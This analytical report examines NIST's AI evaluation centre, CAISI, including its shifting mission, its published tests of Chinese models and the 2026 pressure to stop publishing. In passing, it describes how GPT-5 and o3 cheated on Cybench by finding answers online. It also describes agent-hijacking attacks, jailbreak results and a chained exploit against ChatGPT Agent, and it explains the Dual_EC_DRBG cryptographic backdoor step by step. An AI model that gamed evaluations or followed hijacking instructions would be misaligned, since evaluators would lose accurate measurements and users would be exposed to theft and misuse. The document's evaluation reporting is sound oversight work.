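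Testing doesn't have this problem, because an evaluator doesn't need 240 organizations to agree before it runs a test. The institute signed its memoranda in August 2024 and published results in November. If the institute, which became CAISI in 2025, does more standards work and less testing, it will be shifting toward the slower job.

Testing also fits NIST less well because a calibration laboratory wants a method that gives the same answer whoever uses it, and AI tests are far from that. In the biology tests, giving the same Claude model specialist software raised its score on questions about DNA and protein sequences from well below the human experts' score to above it. Someone trained in measurement might reasonably want to settle the method before publishing a number, but by then the model could be obsolete.

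The same training also has advantages. The joint report gave error bars, described its limits in detail and did not rank products. An evaluator with a less rigorous culture might have announced that one company's model was more dangerous than another's based on a single cyber challenge.

NIST's lack of power also helps it get access. Companies have dealt with it for decades without worrying that it would fine them, and it already knew how to run joint projects with them. A regulator with the legal power could demand a model, but it might get less help from the company's engineers.

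In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing that CAISI should focus on "what NIST is really good at", according to MeriTalk. He meant standards, which he said would help AI spread across many industries. At the same hearing Representative Jay Obernolte, who was preparing a bill to make CAISI permanent, gave more weight to testing, calling CAISI's evaluations essential for building tools that regulators of particular industries could use.

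Kratsios had a point about NIST's strengths, but an evaluator that followed his advice literally would do more work that helps companies sell AI and less that might embarrass them. His argument sounds like a defense of NIST's traditional mission, but it came from the White House, so it isn't evidence that Commerce was steering the center.

The following month NIST announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, using software and making decisions as they go. ExecutiveGov reported three priorities: industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST presented the initiative as a way to strengthen American dominance in AI. It asked for comments by 9 March on security threats and how to assess them, and by 2 April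 on how to identify and authorize agents.

This is a sensible job for NIST. If one company's agent places an order with another's, the two companies need to agree on how each agent proves whom it acts for, and no single developer can settle that alone. I see no sign that the initiative replaced testing, since CAISI went on evaluating new models. In July NIST announced a separate AI Technology Evaluation. It will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

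### The Dual_EC_DRBG affair

At least once, NIST has failed badly to live up to its reputation for neutrality, under pressure from an intelligence agency. In 2006 it approved four methods for generating random numbers. Encryption depends on these numbers being unpredictable, because anyone who can predict them can often work out the secret keys. One method, Dual_EC_DRBG, was much slower than the other three and came largely from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and also breaks into foreign ones.

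The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which mathematicians can add points together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s. In each round it does two things:

output = x(s × Q), with the first 16 bits removed

next s = x(s × P)

Here x() means the horizontal coordinate of a point. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = d × Q. From one output, that person can recover the point s × Q by trying the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. Multiplying it by d gives s × P, whose horizontal coordinate is the next secret number. A little more output shows which guess was right, and from then on the attacker can predict everything the generator produces, which nobody without d can do.

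Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, presented this weakness at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They didn't claim that anyone had planted it, because nobody could tell from the published points whether someone knew d. NIST kept the method as an approved option. One of its cryptographers, John Kelsey, had asked in 2004 where Q came from. A contractor replied that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q openly, and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this in public. NIST released the exchange years later.

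In September 2013 The New York Times reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG. According to an NSA memo, the agency eventually became the standard's sole editor. That December, Reuters reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

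NIST said it would not deliberately weaken a standard. Within days of the first reports it advised people to stop using the method and reopened the document for comment, and in April 2014 it dropped the method from its draft revision. The members of an outside review panel, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest, concluded that NIST needed more cryptographers of its own so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST published principles for its cryptographic work that committed it to openness and transparency. It still consults the NSA, as federal law requires.

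The affair offers little evidence about the Commerce Department, whose interest in selling American technology abroad suffered when foreign customers learned about it. NIST failed because it depended on an agency that knew more than it did and wanted a particular result for its own reasons. CAISI depends in a similar way on AI developers and, to some extent, on the security agencies that help it assess cyber and weapons risks.

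Public comment didn't stop NIST from approving the method. But NIST had published the full design, which let two outsiders, Shumow and Ferguson, find the flaw a year later and leave a record for journalists to return to. Outsiders can check an evaluation of an unreleased model only if the evaluator publishes its methods and results, as the two institutes did in 2024.

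## The 2025 change of mission and the reports on Chinese models

In late 2024 the American and British institutes published two joint tests, both of American models. Between President Trump's return to office in January 2025 and July 2026, the American evaluator published four full evaluations, all of models from Chinese companies. During that period NIST rewrote its research agreements, the Commerce Secretary renamed the institute, and the White House issued a plan that set out what it should study.

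### Rewording the research agreements

NIST changed its agreements with outside researchers first. In March 2025 it sent new terms to members of the institute's consortium, according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a repost of a WIRED article. The list of skills NIST expected of members no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". NIST asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness." It also cut the development of tools for labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin, although standards for authenticating such content had been one of the institute's founding tasks.

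These terms applied to the consortium, not to the memoranda under which OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute their models. Outside researchers therefore learned from them what work the government wanted, but no test of a frontier model changed. The new terms also aren't good evidence of the Commerce Department's influence, because NIST was probably copying the White House. Trump's executive order on AI that January had called for systems "free from ideological bias" and made human flourishing and economic competitiveness aims of national policy.

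### A new name and a new list of tasks

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." This complaint doesn't seem to fit the institute, which had no regulatory power. He also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards."

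Under his predecessor, the U.S. Department of Commerce had described safety as helping innovation. In May 2024 it published the institute's strategic vision, which had two core principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. It wanted countries that respect human rights to write the rules for AI together.

The table compares the tasks that the department gave the institute in 2023 and 2024 with Lutnick's list.

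| Task | Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Yes | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Kept, still voluntary |
| Standards and guidance | Testing, safety and security | Mainly security, plus American dominance of international standards |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Not listed |
| Giving researchers places to run tests | Yes | Not listed |
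| Work with other countries | Writing shared rules with partners | Guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation |
| Foreign AI systems | Not listed | Added: their abilities, security holes, backdoors, political influence and spread |

A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone who knows about it take control of a system or change how it behaves.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all."

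Both had reasonable arguments. CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept testing American models for dangerous abilities. In July, a month after the renaming, its staff were trying to break into OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. But Carvao was right that the new mission put less emphasis on public accountability, and this became clearer once CAISI started publishing again.

### The White House's instructions

In July 2025 the White House published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*. In the plan's opening quotation, Trump calls it a national security imperative for the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance."

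The plan also required NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation.

CAISI's own instructions were more serious. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) praised the plan's section on evaluating frontier models for national security risks, which acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks. The plan's entry in the AGORA policy database, *2025 AI Action Plan*, also lists biosecurity and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, among its priorities. The administration would not have included these if it had wanted to abandon AI safety research altogether.

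In September 2025, NIST described two of the instructions on its website, five days apart. According to CAISI (2025), Trump had instructed the center to work with leading American developers to protect the private sector from security risks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the plan directed CAISI to research frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. NIST mentioned publication only in connection with the Chinese models.

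It is unclear whether Commerce or the White House wanted this. Lutnick had put adversary systems on CAISI's list of tasks a month before the plan appeared, but he said he was acting under Trump's direction. The plan added a presidential instruction to publish.

The National (2026) reported that at the end of May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of its consortium, partly to carry out the plan, and made AI innovation and adoption the consortium's goals. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, so the consortium's work still covered dangerous uses of AI.

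### The DeepSeek evaluation

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that surprised the AI industry in January 2025 with R1, a capable model that it said had cost little to train. Its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers.

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against American frontier models.

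The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and it solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI listed scores for most of these models again in a later report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on six of that report's eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
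|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

The "over 20%" looks like a relative figure. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%. That is a difference of 12 percentage points, but it means Opus 4 solved about 22% more tasks. The gap in cyber was much larger, with GPT-5 solving 84% more tasks than V3.1 on Cybench.

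CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read. For example, an agent asked to summarize a user's inbox might follow an email telling it to send her password to a stranger. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as the American frontier models. NIST's press release didn't give the underlying rates, so the ratio could mean 60% against 5% or 6% against 0.5%.

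The jailbreak result is easier to interpret. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. An ordinary user could therefore get harmful help much more easily from R1-0528. The difference matters less for well-equipped attackers, because an expert can remove the refusals from any open-weight model, including gpt-oss.

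To measure political bias, CAISI counted how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models did. Tom's Hardware noted that CAISI had to write this test because no standard one existed. The test can show whether a model reflects Beijing's views, but not whether an American model reflects Washington's.

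### Lutnick's claim that American AI "dominates"

When Lutnick announced the results, he credited Trump's plan for "a groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI." He said the report was clear "that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted."

CAISI's scientists had been much more careful than Lutnick. In disclaimers that MeriTalk quoted beside his words, they called the results preliminary, warned that the measurements were "known to have methodological limitations", and said that including models in the report didn't "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general."

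The scores support Lutnick on cyber tasks but not in general. V3.1 beat Opus 4, a leading American model, on both mathematics tests and, by half a point, on GPQA. It also beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the Kimi report. Gpt-oss was the only American model in the comparison that users could download, as they could DeepSeek's. A company that wanted to run a model on its own servers and wasn't worried about security could have taken these scores as a reason to choose DeepSeek.

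Critics also questioned CAISI's choice of models. All four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that then had agreements with the center. MeriTalk pointed out that CAISI had left out Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI. Others had found Grok producing misinformation and hateful language, so including it might have narrowed the gap on some of the measures where DeepSeek did badly.

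The cost comparison was the weakest part. CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Crypto News Navigator, not a strong source, objected that users can run DeepSeek's models themselves, and that DeepSeek had recently released newer versions and cut its prices by more than half. The point about running the models is only partly right, since large models need expensive hardware. The new versions and lower prices matter more, if the report of them is accurate. If a job cost $100 on DeepSeek and $65 on GPT-5-mini, halving DeepSeek's price to $50 would make it the cheaper option.

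Politicians used the report almost immediately. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped it would increase support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The security findings were a reasonable argument for the ban, but the cost findings were irrelevant to it. They did help American companies looking for customers, and promoting American companies is part of the Commerce Department's job.

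The department's visible influence was on how the results were presented. After CAISI tested the models, Lutnick announced a winner, though his own scientists had declined to name one. None of this shows that he or his staff changed a score.

### Later reports and the gap in months

CAISI's next reports were drier in tone. In December 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A single censorship figure would have hidden these differences, and American customers would mostly use the model in English.

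The 2025 release had warned that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The Kimi report found that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth of the first-month downloads of DeepSeek's R1 and less than a twentieth of those of gpt-oss, an American model. By these figures, gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1.

In the spring of 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and tried to measure how far behind it was in months. CAISI (2026) borrowed the method from school testing, where examiners estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of right and wrong answers. Here the models are the students. The chance that a model solves a task is

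p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI then put abilities on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds of success.

V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI plotted the best American and Chinese scores over time to express the gap in months. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier.

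The answer depends heavily on the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. On science and mathematics the models' scores were close together in CAISI's tests too, since nearly all of them did well. The gap opened on three benchmarks:

- CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hard cyber challenges, where GPT-5.5 solved 71% and V4 Pro 32%. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample of the tasks.
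- PortBench, on rewriting software in another programming language (78% against 44%).
- ARC-AGI-2, on abstract puzzles (79% against 46%).

CAISI wrote PortBench and hasn't published the questions. This stops developers from training on them, but also stops outsiders from checking the results. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the scores, which is a good defence against the suspicion that it picked tests to make a Chinese model look bad.

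CAISI also found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model on price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where the center compared costs. V4 Pro cost up to 53% less, though on one benchmark it cost 41% more. The center could still report that a Chinese model was good value, although its department had claimed the opposite seven months earlier.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favourable still, judging the model probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out on 16 June 2026. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, though it resisted custom-built attacks less well than American closed models did. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tests of its ability to help build a working exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American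 models did.

CAISI appears to have tried to be fair. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, without which the scores were 5 to 10% lower. It checked its setup by reproducing some of Z.ai's own results. It ran the model on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's online version might behave differently, especially on security and safeguards. In the safeguard tests, the American models ran with their companies' extra filters, while GLM-5.2 had none. That comparison is fair for someone who downloads GLM-5.2, but not necessarily for someone who uses Z.ai's service.

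The report's cover is dated 8 July 2026, but the text includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so somebody edited it after the cover date. Both dates fall after the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments. Either the halt was less complete than reported, or this assessment of a Chinese model was an exception.

In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. CAISI had estimated an eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the two bodies measured different gaps. CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones across five equally weighted fields, so cyber counted for a fifth of the result. UK AISI compared open-weight models with the best available, on cyber alone. Its estimate also came two months later, after the release of GLM-5.2.

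CAISI's cyber result for GLM-5.2 is closer to the British estimate. CAISI found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, about four months before GLM-5.2. That gap is at the short end of the British range. If CAISI had been exaggerating the American lead to please its department, its cyber estimate should have been longer than the British one.

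### Why the published evaluations are of Chinese models

NIST's list of the center's publications to June 2026, together with the GLM-5.2 report, gives the following record.

| Published | Model | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | United States |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | United States |
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | China |
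| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | China |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | China |

CAISI was still testing American models. Its published reports are a small and unusual sample of its more than 40 evaluations, and the reports on Chinese models include American models' scores throughout for comparison.

The president's instructions explain much of CAISI's focus on Chinese models. NIST said the DeepSeek evaluation was a response to the Action Plan. Lutnick's mission statement had already suggested this focus a month before the plan, so CAISI would probably have studied Chinese models without it, though perhaps less publicly.

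Access is another reason. The Chinese models were open-weight, so CAISI could download them without asking permission or making commitments. To test American companies' closed models, it depends on the companies' cooperation, which it could lose if it published a damaging report.

In July 2025, CAISI's staff found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that looked useless to an attacker. They combined the flaws with a hijacking attack that, in about half of their attempts, let them take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI told OpenAI, which fixed the problem within one business day. The public learned the details from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI published its own note two weeks later, which was three paragraphs long and referred readers to the companies' posts.

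Reporting a flaw privately so the company can fix it is normal practice in computer security, and it probably protected users better than a public report would have. But OpenAI had fixed these flaws before anyone published anything, so secrecy no longer protected users when CAISI wrote its note. CAISI left it to OpenAI to describe what happened, and OpenAI presented it as a success for voluntary cooperation. When DeepSeek's agents proved easy to hijack, CAISI described the failures itself and the Commerce Secretary called foreign AI dangerous.

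Confidentiality can't be the whole explanation. The institute published its evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 after signing memoranda with both companies. Anyone can download gpt-oss, just as they can DeepSeek's models, so CAISI could have written a separate report on its abilities and safeguards without permission. Instead, CAISI tested it only for comparison. One innocent explanation is that Chinese companies made the strongest open-weight models for much of this period, so those models were more worth reporting on.

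CAISI has occasionally published unflattering findings about American models. In a post on cheating in evaluations, NIST reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved Cybench challenges in three instances by finding the answers online, and that o3 had done so once. It found no such cases among the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked. But few people outside the field would read a technical post about how to run tests, and Lutnick didn't issue a statement about it.

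The terms may have become stricter since. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (May 2026) reported that CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. If the new agreements limit what CAISI may publish about American models, that restriction would come partly from the Commerce Department. The text of the agreements would be the best evidence of it.

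## The 2026 halt to publication and the move towards the White House

In steps between April and November 2026, officials around President Trump took over much of the Commerce Department's say in how CAISI worked. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials who talked to reporters. The table lists the main events and who was behind them, where published accounts identify anyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who acted |
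|---|---|---|
| April | Removal of Collin Burns after four days as director; Chris Fall replaces him | White House (the removal) |
| About mid-April | Invitation to two White House officials to co-manage CAISI | Commerce Secretary Lutnick |
| 5 May | Testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | CAISI |
| Later in May | Removal of the announcement from the web | Commerce, on White House instructions |
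| Early June | Executive order on voluntary review of new models | President Trump |
| About 10 June | News of a request to stop publishing model assessments | National Cyber Director Cairncross and other officials |
| Mid-June | Order to Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models | Commerce, after a contest among presidential advisers |
| 17 and 23 July | Assessments of two Chinese models | CAISI, the second with UK AISI |
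| 20 July | Confirmation of Fall's resignation | Fall |
| August | Questions about the missing reports | Congress |
| 29 September | Order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" | President Trump |
| 12 October | News of a plan to move three officials to the White House | White House |
| 8 November | News that staff had to report informally to a White House office | Not identified |

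### Burns, Fall and the May agreements

The White House asked Burns to resign just after he started. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, his former employer, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Hindustan Times repost of a Wall Street Journal article from June. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

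His past work as a researcher at Anthropic could have been a fair objection, since he would have had a conflict of interest when testing the company's models. But everyone involved could have seen that before he started. Neither explanation has much to do with Commerce's interest in economic growth.

Lutnick himself may have brought the White House into CAISI. In October the news site The Information quoted a senior Commerce official as saying that Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to co-manage it. CNA, which carried a Reuters summary of the report, names them as Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The invitation would have come at about the time Fall replaced Burns.

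The claim is second-hand, and a Commerce official has a reason to present Lutnick as the host rather than the loser of a dispute. But if it is true, Cairncross already had a role in running CAISI when he asked it to stop publishing in June.

On 5 May CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They covered testing before and after release, and allowed for testing in classified environments with evaluators from across the government. Fall called independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications". The agreements therefore allowed secret work with the security agencies a month before CAISI was reportedly first asked to stop publishing.

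The announcement disappeared from the web before the end of the month. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed it without explanation, while Hindustan Times reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take it down. Both reports can be right, since Commerce could have acted on the White House's instruction. The White House was still working on its executive order on AI testing at the time. The announcement that CAISI had signed up three more developers may have been removed because it would have strengthened CAISI's claim to a job that the president had not yet assigned.

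The text is still on a press release site, under the names of CAISI and its three new partners. Its removal doesn't seem to have cancelled the agreements. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that it was testing frontier models as before.

### The request to stop publishing

Trump signed the order in early June. It asks developers to submit new models for review but doesn't require them to. Stanciuc (2026) called the order "slimmed-down" in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Even so, it was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more when the government evaluated models. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats and left CAISI out.

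Within days, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Journal. Hindustan Times names nobody from Commerce among those who made the request. CAISI could keep testing models and working with other agencies.

NIST's legal powers belong to the Commerce Secretary, not to the National Cyber Director, so the request could work only if Commerce agreed. Lutnick had loudly promoted CAISI's DeepSeek report the previous September and could have defended the center's right to publish. No account suggests that he did, so Commerce seems to have consented to the halt.

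The White House gave little explanation. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called Trump's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation. Waiting for the order to take effect is a reasonable ground for a short pause, because a government still deciding who clears test results may not want one office publishing them. But it is a weak reason for a long pause, and press accounts give no end date.

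CAISI could publish because it was a civilian agency. Analysts told the Journal that it would probably stop sharing findings with the public and other researchers if security agencies gained more control. This complicates the case against housing safety testing in Commerce. The department promotes business, yet it had let CAISI publish for a year and a half, and the pressure to stop came from security officials.

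The industry's position was also unexpected. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power, and in early June it published a policy blueprint that called for giving the center more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, praised the center's testing and its relationships with companies. OpenAI may have thought CAISI was good at its job. It may also have preferred to be tested by CAISI, which it knew and which can't block a release, rather than by security officials who might delay a model they judged too dangerous. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow deployment.

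### What CAISI published after June

Garance Burke wrote in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) that the center "has stopped publishing its research". Transformer had reported in July that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Neither statement matches the record on the center's website.

NIST published CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. The next evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was finished on 8 July and released on 17 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later, and the two institutes updated it on 12 August. CAISI's news list at NIST also has a later entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August.

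The public gap lasted eleven weeks, only about five of them after the reported request. CAISI had left a longer gap, of at least four months, between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone who looked only at the publication dates would not notice a halt, because CAISI published model assessments faster in the summer of 2026 than in the previous winter.

The Kimi K3 assessment was unusually quick. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to let people download it by 27 July, so the institutes published their results before then. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

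One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model progresses from crashing the program towards taking control of it. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

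The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in, though they noted that the simulation had no defenders.

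These reports appeared while the administration was arguing about whether to restrict Chinese models. According to Straight Arrow News, citing Axios, Commerce had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their software. The National Security Agency and Cairncross's office had also considered an advisory against Chinese AI labs in 2025. Officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked both measures, but the release of Kimi K3 revived the argument.

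CAISI's work was therefore useful to people in the White House and in Commerce, which may be why it could publish these assessments. Supporters of restrictions could cite the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack, while opponents could cite how far the model was behind the leading American ones.

The halt is hard to defend as a way of hiding which models are good at hacking, because CAISI published that information in July. Its report on GLM-5.2 includes three American models tested with their companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off. On ExploitBench, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38%, against 21% for GLM-5.2 in that version of the test. The developers must have kept cooperating, or at least not withdrawn the access they had already given.

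But these American models appear only for comparison with a Chinese one, as in CAISI's earlier reports. The last report devoted to an American model dated from December 2024, so the June request can't have ended a series of them. It could have blocked a series that was about to begin, but outsiders can't tell.

Most likely, Cairncross and his colleagues did ask CAISI to stop publishing, CAISI complied for about five weeks, and assessments of Chinese models then resumed. Nothing on CAISI's website indicates that anyone has cleared it to publish on American models again.

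### The export-control order against Anthropic

In mid-June, Commerce barred Anthropic from offering its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign users on national security grounds, according to Straight Arrow News. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a 2026 news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the order to the day before GLM-5.2's release and reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Anthropic may have gone further than blocking foreign customers because a company that sells to anyone with an account can't easily check its users' nationality.

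Commerce has long controlled exports of sensitive technology while also helping American companies sell abroad. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler, oversees those controls from a different part of the department than NIST. So the department can restrict a model, even though the evaluator it houses can't.

Commerce used that power against one of the country's leading AI companies, which had an obvious drawback. The DeepLearning.AI item argued that such restrictions made open-weight models more attractive, and the strongest of these came from China. Commerce signed the order anyway, so its interest in growth does not always prevail over caution.

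The order is still an imperfect test of that idea, because the administration was already feuding with Anthropic, and a ministry can favour an industry while punishing one unpopular company in it. But the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and it had no comparable feud with OpenAI.

Commerce signed the order, but it doesn't seem to have made the decision alone. Transformer describes a struggle for influence that involved Sacks, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Politico had named seven officials involved in the White House's first response to Mythos. Two of them, Lutnick and Kessler, were from Commerce, and none were from NIST or CAISI.

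CAISI did more than run tests. Officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the technology could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the Monday after that first response. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for terms easier on the industry. Bessent had wanted testing to give more weight to security, so even officials who favoured caution did not always want restrictions.

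Transformer inferred from who was in the discussions that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. This is an outsider's judgement, and the lack of influence may have an innocent explanation. Nobody seriously disputed that Mythos could carry out cyberattacks. If the tests confirmed this, they added little, because officials already agreed on the facts and were arguing about what to do, which a test can't settle.

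Tests could still have informed part of the decision, for example by showing how much more dangerous the two models were than the models foreigners could still use. CAISI's July scores offer a little evidence on this. Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line, scored well above GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but below it on a set of hard hacking puzzles, 66% to 71%. NIST lists no report on Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so the public can't compare the order with the measurements.

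Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable lists vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI, and so does OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6. CAISI may have reported its findings privately or in classified form, but in June there was little public sign of anyone acting on them.

### From Commerce to the White House

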